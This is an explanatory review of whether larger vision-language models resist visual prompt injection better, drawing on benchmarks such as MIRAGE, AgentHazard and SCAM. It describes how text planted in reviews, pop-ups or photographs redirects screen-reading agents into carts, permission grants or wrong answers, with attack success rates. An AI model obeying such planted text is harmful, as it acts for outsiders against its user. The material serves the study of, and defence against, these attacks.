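# Model size and vulnerability to visual injection in screen-reading AI agents

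## How text on a screen can redirect an AI agent, and what a model family is

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a phone or computer through its graphical user interface, the screens, buttons and menus made for people. It takes in a picture of the screen and chooses taps, clicks or typing to carry out a user's task. In visual injection, an outsider places content on the screen so that the agent reading it acts for the outsider instead of the user. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of these attacks on phone agents, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find reviews of a product that discuss its battery life. On the product page, a stranger has planted a review telling the reader to put the product in the cart. The agent abandons the search and taps the cart button.

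Developers tend to release the models behind these agents in several sizes. Whether planted text redirects the bigger models less often depends partly on what researchers count as a successful attack, which varies between studies. It also depends on what "bigger" means, which is less clear than the model names suggest.

### From screenshot to tap

The agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model outputs commands, which ordinary software carries out because the model cannot operate the phone itself. In the cycle described in Google's developer documentation, the software sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns a suggested action, such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke. The software performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the same goal. This repeats until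 the task is complete, an error occurs or something stops the process, such as a safety block.

The agents that Guo and colleagues tested choose one of six actions at each turn: tap, enter text, swipe, go back, wait, or end the task. Commercial tools now adhere less strictly to one action per screenshot. According to OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation, the software runs a list of actions before it captures the screen again, so a model misled by one screenshot may take several steps before it sees the next.

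In the battery-life case, the model receives the user's sentence and an image containing a product title, a price, a cart button and some reviews. The shop's programmers wrote the button's label, the seller wrote the description and a stranger wrote the review. The app stores these separately, but the screen image contains only pixels, often showing all the text in the same typeface, with no record of who wrote what. People use conventions to tell them apart, such as where buttons and reviews usually appear and the fact that reviews aren't instructions to follow. A VLM can also infer authorship from layout and wording, but it can get this wrong.

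Chat models have a coarse way of marking where their input comes from. Developers divide the input by role, with one part for the user and another for tool results. This helps little if the screenshot goes into the user's part. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of attacks through images, followed the official input format for the commercial models it tested, and so put the untrusted image in the same part as the user's words.

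Users of ordinary apps also act as an unintended safeguard, because they skip irrelevant text and don't notice very faint text. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) points out that a phone agent takes in the screen without a person in between, so even content that users would overlook can reach the model. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation warns that instructions on webpages or in images might override the user's, although the company has trained its model to resist them and added a further layer of defence.

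### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker with little access, who can write wherever ordinary users can, in comments, reviews or messages, but cannot change the agent, the app or the operating system. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), an earlier benchmark for phone agents, makes similar assumptions. Its attackers are sellers, advertisers and social media users who publish through an app's normal channels, while everything else stays secure. A seller might word a listing so that an agent buys the item without permission, or a social media user might get an agent to share its owner's contacts or photos.

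The attacker does not need to know much either. In *VPI-Bench*, which tests agents on computers, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design. This attacker can put the same text in many places and wait for agents to encounter it.

Other studies give the attacker more options. *MobileProbe* (2026) lets an unprivileged outsider on Android use notifications and fake dialog boxes from repackaged apps, as well as emails and messages. In *GhostEI-Bench*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) use a helper app on the device to show a pop-up at a chosen moment, such as just before the agent enters sensitive data. A pop-up is presumably harder to ignore than the fourth review on a page, so a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to the other.

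Visual injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a bomb. In visual injection the user is the victim, and the attacker often wants an action that would be fine if the user had asked for it, such as adding a product to a cart. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't obviously help. Cao and colleagues similarly object that most guard models (separate models that screen inputs and outputs) aim to stop harmful content, not malicious tasks that look like normal use. Some benchmarks mix the two problems. Of the 110 test cases in GhostEI-Bench, 24 are harmful requests from the user, so a model's overall score partly measures whether it refuses harmful requests.

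Another kind of attack changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that pushes the model towards a chosen action. Computing these changes requires access to the model's internals, and *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial systems don't give outsiders this access. Visual injection doesn't need it, because a model that can read the screen can also read text planted there. People can usually spot the text easily too, as Cao and colleagues concede, but the attack works because the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

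### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attack achieves what the study counts as success. Guo and colleagues set a strict condition. Each of their test cases consists of an injected screenshot *s′*, a harmless user goal *g* and one action *a\** that the attacker wants. If *f*(*s′*, *g*) is the action that the agent chooses, then over *N* cases

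$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[f(s', g) = a^*\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets confused by the planted text and taps some third thing does not add to the total. The action that the attacker wants from the agent is the attack intent. There are eleven in the benchmark, among them making the agent wait, open a link, follow an account or grant a permission, and each corresponds to one of the six actions. Five of the eleven come down to a tap. The test ends after a single action, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and undone it.

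Yang and colleagues use a looser measure. They place harmless icons on a screenshot near the correct button, then record whether the agent's click misses the correct target and, separately, whether it lands on a planted icon. Their main rate counts all misses. To avoid counting ordinary errors, they discard any screen that a tested model got wrong before the icons were added. The attack runs for several rounds with three tries in each, and a single miss in any of them counts as a success. A 40% rate on this measure would therefore mean something very different from a 40% rate on the strict one.

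Longer tasks allow more ways to count a successful attack. Cao and colleagues report attempted and completed attacks separately, since an agent may start the attacker's task and fail halfway. Chen and colleagues record full and partial successes, and their "vulnerability rate" excludes cases where the agent failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. In their tests of UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small model tuned for operating screens, the attack succeeded fully in 20 of 110 cases and partly in 16 more. The success rate is 18% if only full successes count and 33% if partial ones count too. Excluding the 46 cases of ordinary failure raises the 33% to a vulnerability rate of 56%. Smaller models tend to fail more on their own, so the choice of denominator can bias a comparison between sizes.

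### Inside a vision-language model

Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight family, meaning that anyone can download the models. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts in each model. A vision encoder turns the screenshot into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe each patch of the image. A small connector, called a merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token" in the form that the language model takes. (Tokens are the units a language model works on; in text, a token is a word or a piece of one.) The language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's request and writes out the action. A planted sentence and a button label therefore both reach the language model as visual tokens, in the same sequence as the user's instructions.

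A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases together, with broadly the same design and training. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and "8B" means 8 billion parameters. The Qwen team built the six sizes of Qwen3-VL on its Qwen3 text models, and the layer counts below are the ones the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for those text models.

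| Qwen3-VL model | Type | Parameters active per token | Vision encoder | Layers in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | dense | all | 300M | 28 |
| 4B | dense | all | 300M | 36 |
| 8B | dense | all | 400M | 36 |
| 32B | dense | all | 400M | 64 |
| 30B-A3B | mixture-of-experts | about 3B | 400M | 48 |
| 235B-A22B | mixture-of-experts | 22B | 400M | 94 |

Between 8B and 32B, the vision encoder stays the same size and nearly all the growth is in the language model. The team's own test scores fit this. In the versions that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, the 8B model scores 896 and the 32B model 895 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. The same two models score 47.6 and 57.3 on AndroidWorld, where a model has to complete tasks on a phone. The larger model is better at completing these tasks but reads text about equally well on OCRBench, so a planted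 review should be about equally legible to both. Comparisons that include the 2B or 4B models are harder to interpret, because those models have a smaller encoder as well as a smaller language model.

The 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B models are dense, which means that every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate small networks, or "experts", and a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of them, as the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains for an earlier generation. In Qwen3, each token goes to 8 of 128 experts. The name 30B-A3B means that the model has about 30 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active for any one token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the exact figures for the underlying text model as 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion.

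Guo and colleagues tested three members of this family, 8B, 30B-A3B and 32B, whose order by size depends on which parameters are counted. 30B-A3B has nearly four times as many total parameters as 8B but uses less than half as many on a given token, so it ranks second by total parameters and smallest by active parameters. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts base models performed about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters, which would make 30B-A3B roughly equivalent to a dense 16B model. That is a rough rule from general benchmarks, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for resistance to injection. Only the step from 8B to 32B is an increase in size between models of the same type.

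### Why compare within a family

Comparing an 8B model from one company with a 30B model from another reveals little about the effect of size, because the two will also differ in training data, image encoder, instruction training and any defenses against injection. Much of this stays constant within the Qwen3-VL family. Its developers describe one course of pre-training for all the models. They first train only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, text in images and similar material, and then train all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. They also describe a single effort to collect examples of operating phones, desktops and websites.

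Comparing models of different sizes in the Qwen family is still not a controlled experiment, which would require training the same model at several sizes and changing nothing else. The Qwen team wanted each model to be as good as possible, and it trained the smaller ones differently. Among the Qwen3 text models, 8B and 30B-A3B learned their final skills by distillation: they trained on answers from a stronger "teacher" model, either 32B or 235B-A22B, and then adjusted their own answers to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. The 32B model instead went through the full course of post-training, including reinforcement learning with rewards for following instructions and using tools correctly. For Qwen3-VL, the team again used distillation to improve what it calls "lightweight models". If the 32B model is misled less often than the 8B one, the reason may be its extra parameters or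 its different training, and comparing the released models alone can't show which.

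## The case that larger models in a family resist injection better

In the Qwen3-VL family, planted text misleads the larger models less often, which is mostly what someone choosing between released models wants to know, whatever the cause. The attacks that Guo and colleagues built succeeded in 28.9% of cases against the 8B model, 25.0% against 30B-A3B and 23.0% against 32B. Moving from 8B to 32B means about 59 fewer wrong actions per thousand attacked screens. The person running the agent gets this reduction just by switching models, without building a filter or retraining.

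Larger models also did better against attacks that a different team wrote, in tests of OpenAI's models, and on photographs of household objects with misleading labels. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one benchmark, although some of these comparisons are less clear-cut than they first appear.

### The benchmark

Guo and colleagues started with 96 screenshots from ten apps: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, WhatsApp, Telegram, Amazon, Temu, Shop and Spotify. Each screenshot had to include at least one area that an ordinary user could fill. AI models located these areas, generated a harmless user goal and wrote text meant to steer the agent towards one of the eleven attack intents. An image editor then added the text to the screenshot in the app's own style. After automatic checks for visual flaws, the team trimmed the set so that nearly all the intents appeared about equally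 often. This left 353 screenshot-goal pairs and 1,111 attacked samples.

The team gave five models the same images and goals through the same interface, and each model returned one action per sample. The five were the three Qwen models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (30.2%) and the open-weight GLM-4.5V (28.6%). Nobody tuned the planted text to any one Qwen model's weaknesses, so the comparison within the family is fair in that respect.

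Guo and colleagues made the goals vague so that failures would reflect the injection and not difficulty in seeing the screen. Each goal must leave at least three sensible places to tap, including the areas available for planted text. But a vague goal also lets a model tap the planted item by coincidence, and the team did not measure how often the models would have tapped the same spot on a clean screenshot. A small fraction of the planted texts are also broken fragments of 3 to 12 characters, which probably mislead no model and so make the models look slightly more alike than they are.

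### A second set of attacks

Guo and colleagues also tested the models on attacks from AgentHazard, the test set behind *Hijacking JARVIS*. Its makers collected 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps. Annotators chose screens that a third party could alter and wrote one-step tasks for them, and language models wrote the misleading content. Guo and colleagues redrew that content on the original screenshots for the three apps that appear in both sets (Spotify, Temu and X) and scored the results by their own strict rule.

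| Qwen3-VL model | Active parameters per token | ASR, Guo and colleagues' attacks, ten apps (1,111 samples) | ASR, Guo and colleagues' attacks, three shared apps (376 samples) | ASR, AgentHazard attacks, three shared apps (304 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 28.9% (26.3–31.6) | 31.9% (27.4–36.8) | 46.4% (40.9–52.0) |
| 30B-A3B | about 3B | 25.0% (22.6–27.7) | 26.9% (22.6–31.6) | 31.6% (26.6–37.0) |
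| 32B | 32B | 23.0% (20.6–25.5) | 23.4% (19.4–27.9) | 33.2% (28.2–38.7) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far each rate could be off because the sample is limited.

Going from 8B to 32B cuts the success rate of the AgentHazard attacks by 13 points, more than twice the reduction on the full benchmark. Most of that difference is because the AgentHazard attacks are stronger to begin with. In relative terms, the 32B model's rate is 28% lower than the 8B model's on the AgentHazard attacks and 27% lower on Guo and colleagues' own attacks in the same three apps. Two attack sets are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, a larger model stops a similar share of the successful attacks whether they are strong or mild, so many strong attacks still succeed. The 32B model did slightly worse against the AgentHazard attacks than the 8B model did against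 Guo and colleagues' milder ones.

The order of the two larger models also changes between the two sets. On the AgentHazard attacks, 30B-A3B did slightly better than 32B, so the rate does not fall steadily with size. The 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the AgentHazard samples cover only two attack intents. Both larger models beat the 8B model on both sets.

### Could the difference be chance?

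A simple test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance would produce. The result is called *z*, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be luck. For 8B against 32B on the full benchmark, treating all the samples as independent,

$$z = \frac{0.289 - 0.230}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.289 \times 0.711}{1111} + \dfrac{0.230 \times 0.770}{1111}}} \approx 3.2$$

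The same calculation gives about 2.1 for 8B against 30B-A3B, and only about 1.1 for 30B-A3B against 32B. So the step from 8B to 32B looks real, but the step from 30B-A3B to 32B could easily be noise. Models also usually choose their output with some randomness, which is another reason to ignore very small gaps. *evalci* (2026), which presents a library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

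However, the samples are not independent, and this matters in two ways that pull in opposite directions.

One is that every model saw the same samples. Some planted texts are persuasive and fool almost any model, while others fool none, and neither kind helps to tell two models apart. The informative samples are those on which one model fell for the attack and the other did not. A paired test uses this by comparing the models sample by sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference between models *A* and *B* as

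$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. The more the models tend to fail on the same samples, the smaller the error and the more convincing a given gap. Guo and colleagues' published rates don't reveal *r*. If it were 0.5, the value in one of Miller's worked examples, *z* for 8B against 32B would rise from 3.2 to about 4.5. This is the right kind of test for the question, and it would probably strengthen the case for size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful.

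The samples are also clustered, which weakens the case. Guo and colleagues made all 1,111 from only 96 screenshots, or about 12 from each. If the layout of one Temu page confuses the 8B model, that page can cause as many as a dozen failures, which are much weaker evidence than a dozen failures on different pages. The confidence intervals in the table ignore this clustering. When Miller corrected for clustering on three standard tests of language models, the standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times the uncorrected ones. The ratio was 1.9 on the test whose clusters are closest in size to these, a set of maths problems that each appear in about ten languages.

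A ratio of 1.9 would reduce the unpaired *z* from 3.2 to about 1.7, below the usual threshold, and the paired *z* from 4.5 to about 2.4, still above it. The true ratio for a paired comparison is probably smaller, because Miller's ratios are for a single model's score, and subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels out whatever makes a page hard for both. A proper analysis would combine the two corrections. Miller gives a formula for this, and resampling whole screenshots instead of single samples would also work. Both methods require each model's result on each sample.

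The per-app rates that Guo and colleagues publish allow a cruder check that largely avoids both problems, which is to treat each app as a single observation and compare the two models within it. The 32B model had the lower rate in all ten apps. If the two models were equally vulnerable, one of them would have the lower rate in every app only about once in 500 tries. The average gap across apps is just under 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 9 points. The team chose these apps for their popularity, not at random, so the interval doesn't strictly extend to other apps, but the result is hard to attribute to a few odd screenshots. The same check shows no clear difference between 30B-A3B and 32B. The 32B model had the lower rate in eight of the ten apps, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

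The gap between the 8B and 32B models is therefore probably real, though it could be less than half or more than one and a half times the headline figure.

### Which parameters count

Guo and colleagues write that attack success rate (ASR) within the family "decreases monotonically with parameter count". This is true only of total parameters. When the models are ordered by the parameters active for each token (30B-A3B, 8B, 32B), ASR rises from 25.0% to 28.9% and then falls to 23.0%. The 30B-A3B model, which uses the least compute per token, had a lower ASR than the dense 8B model by about 4 points on the full benchmark and by 15 on the AgentHazard attacks.

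This rules out the simplest explanation for why size might help, that a bigger model computes more per token and so makes better decisions. 30B-A3B computes less per token than 8B but has far more parameters. *Theia* (2026), which used a later model of the same type, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, describes the design as a way to expand what a model knows without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it. Perhaps resistance to injection depends on that stored knowledge, for instance about what reviews look like and who writes them.

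Depth would explain the figures equally well, since the number of layers rises in the same order as total parameters. Three models also can't establish much of a trend, since three unrelated numbers would fall in any given order one time in six. Guo and colleagues did not include the family's largest model, 235B-A22B, which would have been a useful fourth point. It has by far the most total parameters and the most layers, but fewer active parameters than the 32B model. It should resist injection less well than 32B if resistance depends on active parameters, and better if it depends on total parameters or depth.

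The mixture-of-experts model, 30B-A3B, shows no statistically significant difference from the 32B model on either attack set, with about a tenth of the active parameters. This is good news for someone running an agent, although the computer still needs enough memory to hold all 30 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's models

*Hijacking JARVIS* compares GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has not published the size of either, but it offers the mini model as the smaller and cheaper one. The paper reports a misleading rate, which is how often a model follows the misleading content. When the models worked from screenshots alone, the rate was 42.3% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o also had the lower rate when the models got a text description of the screen, either alone or with the screenshot. On average, the rates were 38.5% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

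The same team ran live tasks on an Android emulator, using six agent designs that could run on either GPT-4o or the mini model. Against handwritten attacks, GPT-4o followed the misleading content less often than the mini model in five of the six designs. The exception was AutoDroid, which reads a text description of the screen instead of the image. It followed the misleading content 25.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 20.1% with the mini model.

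This is decent support from a different developer, and the gap is larger than in the Qwen family. It is weaker evidence about size, because OpenAI discloses so little about how the two models differ. GPT-4o was also more accurate on clean screenshots, at 72.6% against 68.2%, though that 4-point difference is smaller than the 10-point difference in misleading rates.

### Misleading words in photographs

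Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment with *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". The researchers asked each model what the picture shows and gave it two options, the object and the word on the note. They then repeated the test on the same photographs with the writing covered.

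The note doesn't tell the model to do anything, so this is not injection in the full sense. But it isolates one skill that resisting injection also requires, which is keeping text in an image from overriding everything else the model knows about the scene. It also has the clean comparison that Guo and colleagues' benchmark lacks.

| Model | Correct with the writing covered | Correct with the misleading word |
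|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |

In both LLaVA, a family of open research models, and Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model scores more than 20 points higher than the smallest when the image contains a misleading word. All six models recognise nearly every object when the writing is covered, so better object recognition in general does not explain the gap. GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o-mini with the misleading word, at 96.8% against 84.7%.

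The LLaVA models in the test all use the same vision encoder, which is easily fooled by written words when tested alone. The 34B model's resistance must therefore come from its language model or from how the parts were trained together. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 99 image-recognition models of the kind used as vision encoders and found no noticeable link between their size and their resistance to misleading words. If size helps, it seems to help in the language model, which also accounts for nearly all of the growth from Qwen3-VL 8B to 32B.

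The middle rows of the table don't fit the case well. LLaVA 13B has nearly twice the parameters of the 7B model and does no better. Gemma 3 12B does 6 points worse than the 4B model, too large a gap to be noise with this many photographs. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists the same encoder type and dimensions for both Gemma models, so a different encoder doesn't explain the gap. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting with digital lettering, the two Gemma models tied and LLaVA 13B fell 6 points behind the 7B model. In both families, all of the improvement comes between the medium model and the large one.

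The step from LLaVA 13B to LLaVA 34B changes the language model as well as its size, from Vicuna to Yi, which comes from a different developer. The choice of language model can matter a great deal even at similar sizes. Another LLaVA model, with the same encoder and an 8B language model from Meta's Llama 3 family, got only 39.5% right with the misleading word, 19 points below LLaVA 7B. Size is an even poorer guide across families. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 71.0%, well below LLaVA 34B. Gemma 3 is a cleaner comparison than LLaVA, and its 27B model has a large lead over both smaller models.

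Westerhoff and colleagues tried to test the encoder's role directly. They trained a 7B LLaVA model in which a more robust encoder replaced the usual one, keeping the language model and training data the same. Accuracy with the misleading word fell from 54.7% to 45.5%, and accuracy with the writing covered fell from 97.2% to 89.7%. The experiment mainly shows that a more robust encoder does not automatically make a better model. It does not confirm that resistance depends mainly on the language model, because the new model also did worse without the misleading word, and the team did not adjust the training to suit the new encoder.

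### Why a larger model might resist

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model can compensate for the vision encoder's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues argue that attacks that try to redirect a tap within the same screen succeed less often than the clearest lures because the user's goal supplies "an opposing signal". It is therefore plausible that larger models resist injection better because they keep better track of the user's goal and the context of what they read.

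To resist the injection in the battery-life example, a model has to connect the facts that the sentence about the cart is in a review, that strangers write reviews, and that putting the product in the cart does not help find comments about the battery. None of this requires better vision. This is consistent with the Qwen team's scores, in which the 32B model reads text no better than the 8B model but completes more phone tasks.

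Larger models might resist injection better because they have more layers in which to relate the planted sentence to the user's request. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, information from the vision encoder enters the language model at its input and again at each of its first three layers. That leaves 33 layers in the 8B model and 61 in the 32B model. It is unknown whether the extra layers serve this purpose.

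All of this is a hypothesis. Neither team looked inside the models to see how they weigh the goal against the planted text, and neither varied the goal, which would be fairly easy to do. If larger models resist because they keep following the goal, their advantage should grow when the goal is specific and plainly conflicts with what the attacker wants, and shrink when the goal is vague. Guo and colleagues deliberately used only vague goals, so their benchmark may understate the advantage. Attacks that aim to get a permission granted succeeded 19% of the time against the 8B model and 8% against the 32B model, which fits the hypothesis, but that result comes from only about 100 samples.

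The 32B model may also just make fewer mistakes of every kind, including accidental taps on the planted item. The results with photographs count against this as a general explanation, because there the larger models' advantage appears only when the misleading word is visible. For phone screens, answering the question requires tests that first check what each model does with a clean version of the screen, as Yang and colleagues did with planted icons.

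## The case that larger models are no safer because they read and obey better

A planted review can redirect an agent only if the model reads it, follows its instructions and can perform the action. Larger models tend to be better at reading text in images, following instructions and completing tasks. Developers want these abilities, but they also help attackers. On this view, small models are protected partly by their weakness in these areas, and the decline in vulnerability with size in the Qwen3-VL family is only one part of a longer curve.

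### Three steps that an attack needs

The argument is easier to check as a product of three probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{carry out} \mid \text{followed})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It holds exactly whenever success requires all three steps. It leaves out lucky successes, such as when a model happens to tap the planted review without reading it.

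The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model (invented) | Reads the text | Follows it, if read | Carries it out, if followed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The small and middle models are equally likely to follow planted text they have read, but attacks succeed far more often against the middle model, mostly because it reads better. The large model is half as likely as either to follow the text, yet it is only slightly safer than the small one. If it followed the text 30% of the time, still well below the other models' 50%, its ASR would be 0.29 and it would be less safe than the small model.

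The small model's protection is also fragile. If larger type let it read 95% of the planted text, its ASR would rise from 0.27 to 0.43. The same change would barely raise the large model's ASR, because that model already reads almost all of the text. Once a model reads and acts almost perfectly, its ASR can change much only if it follows planted text more or less often, and the formula does not imply that larger models follow it less often.

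### Early evidence from weaker models

Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, wrote instructions in a white margin above 500 images, telling the model to drop the user's task and do another one. They calculated the attack's success rate by multiplying how often the model switched to the attacker's task by how often it then got that task right. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, switched in 17.0% of cases and was right in 92.9% of those, for a success rate of 15.8%. InstructBLIP, a 13B research model, switched in 4.4% of cases but was right in only 40.9% of those, so more than half of the attacks it obeyed failed.

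Across the five models, attack success correlated strongly (0.861) with accuracy at reading text in images. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. The models also came from different families and differed in much more than reading skill. When the team supplied the same instructions as ordinary text, the models switched tasks more often, even GPT-4V, which read the images well. Something besides legibility therefore also made GPT-4V less likely to follow the instructions in images.

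*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use text-based tools, also found failures at the last step, where weaker models often could not complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

Vulnerability does not always rise at first as models grow, however. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger text models do worse, found that resistance to prompt injection first improved with size and then deteriorated. This is the reverse of the pattern in the invented example, possibly because text models don't have to make out words in an image, so better reading can't raise the attack's success rate among the smaller ones.

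### Models that read the text but don't obey it

In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (October 2025), Zhu tested reading and following separately. Zhu put instructions on a photograph of a tiger and asked each model what the picture showed and, in a separate question, what text was in the image. All the models could report the text, including a 3B one. Only LLaVA 72B, Qwen-VL-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4 models obeyed a simple instruction to reply with a greeting, and only the GPT-4 models obeyed a harder one to pretend that the tiger was another animal. The 8B, 13B and 32B LLaVA models didn't obey either instruction, although they could read both.

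This evidence is limited because Zhu used one photograph and recorded only whether each model passed or failed. It shows that a model can read an instruction without following it, but not how often this happens.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, ran a much larger test. They asked a question about each of 2,000 photographs, such as what colour an object was. On each photograph they printed an instruction to answer with one particular word. An attack counted as successful only if the model's reply matched that word exactly. The success rates below are averages over the six words they tried.

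| Model family | ASR at each size |
|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7B: 0%; 13B: 0%; 34B: 0%; 72B: 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: under 1%; 72B: 87% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 8B: under 1%; 38B: 13%; 78B: 3% |
| Ovis 2 | 8B: 17%; 16B: 43%; 34B: 16% |

In LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, the largest model is by far the most vulnerable. In InternVL and Ovis, vulnerability rises and then falls with size, as in the invented example, but the rise seems to have a different cause. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models to write out the instruction in the image, the smaller ones usually could, so poor reading doesn't explain their lower vulnerability. The larger models mainly followed the instruction more readily or more capably.

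Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted a small model as having resisted when it put the attacker's word in a longer sentence. This matters less for a GUI agent, which can tap the wrong button without following any instruction exactly.

When the user's request began by telling the model to ignore text in the image, ASR fell from 87% to 28% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and from 70% to 19% for LLaVA 72B. The images were the same, so the models could presumably read the text as well as before but followed it less. Even with this warning, both 72B models had a much higher ASR than the smallest models in their families had without it.

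These results seem to conflict with Westerhoff and colleagues' experiment with photographs of objects beside sticky notes, where the largest LLaVA model they tested resisted the notes best. The results probably differ because the sticky notes carried a stray word, while Cheng and colleagues printed a command. When Cheng's group cut its sentence to a single word, the word had little effect on the models' answers. A larger model could be better at ignoring an irrelevant word and also more likely to obey an instruction.

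Gemma 3 shows the same contrast. Its 27B model resisted the sticky notes much better than the smaller models did. But *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which tested models that rank passages of text, found that vulnerability to planted instructions rose fairly steadily with size in the Gemma 3 family. The trend in the Qwen3 text models was irregular. One type of attack succeeded against the smallest, at 0.6B, 99.9% of the time, more often than against any of the larger ones.

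Some evidence from the internals of text models also suggests that detecting an attack and complying with it are separate processes. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that early layers of Qwen3-4B already carry information about whether an attack is present, but interventions on the model's internal state had almost no effect on whether it complied until layer 19 of 36.

### Newer models, including Qwen3-VL

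The result hardest to reconcile with the falling trend comes from the Qwen3-VL family itself. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed text in real indoor scenes and photographed them through smart glasses. The text was meant to make the model answer wrongly when a user asked, for example, which way the exit was or whether it was safe to walk ahead. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B and 67% against 235B-A22B, averaged over six scenarios, and the larger model did worse in every scenario.

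The previous generation showed the same pattern, with average rates of 7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 38% for the 72B model. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o-mini, at 28% against 11%, whereas *Hijacking JARVIS* found the opposite on phone screens.

The Qwen3-VL result also counts against the idea that resistance grows with total parameters or depth, since 235B-A22B has more of both. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each scenario seems to rest on only about 26 photographs, but a gap this wide and consistent is hard to attribute to chance. The team also chose planted texts that had worked best in earlier trials, which raised success rates in general, most clearly for the Gemini and Qwen models.

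A more important difference may be that Li and colleagues used the "thinking" versions of both Qwen3-VL models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, while Guo and colleagues used versions that answer directly. This may matter because Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested models that support both modes and found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. It is less clear that more reasoning makes agents more vulnerable to injection in particular. In tests of agents that control robot arms, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found that overall attack success against GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. But the rates for injection alone ranged only from 82% to 91% across all the models and effort levels tested.

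In September 2026, Lee and colleagues reported how well Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones when an image carried a misleading label, instruction, file path or logo. They used 100 real and 100 generated images, and for each model they counted only the images it had classified correctly without the attack. Either the 9B or the 27B model had the highest attack success rate in seven of ten settings.

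That is weak support, because chance alone would produce about the same count. With three models, one of the two larger ones would come top in two-thirds of settings even if size made no difference. Two of the ten settings were controls that used random words, and without them the count is six of eight, still close to two-thirds.

Attacks that tried to make the model call a real photograph fake succeeded 68% of the time on average at 4B, and 90% at both 9B and 27B. Attacks that tried to make it call a fake photograph real averaged 59%, 54% and 57% at the same three sizes. The only large increase was in the real-to-fake direction, between 4B and 9B.

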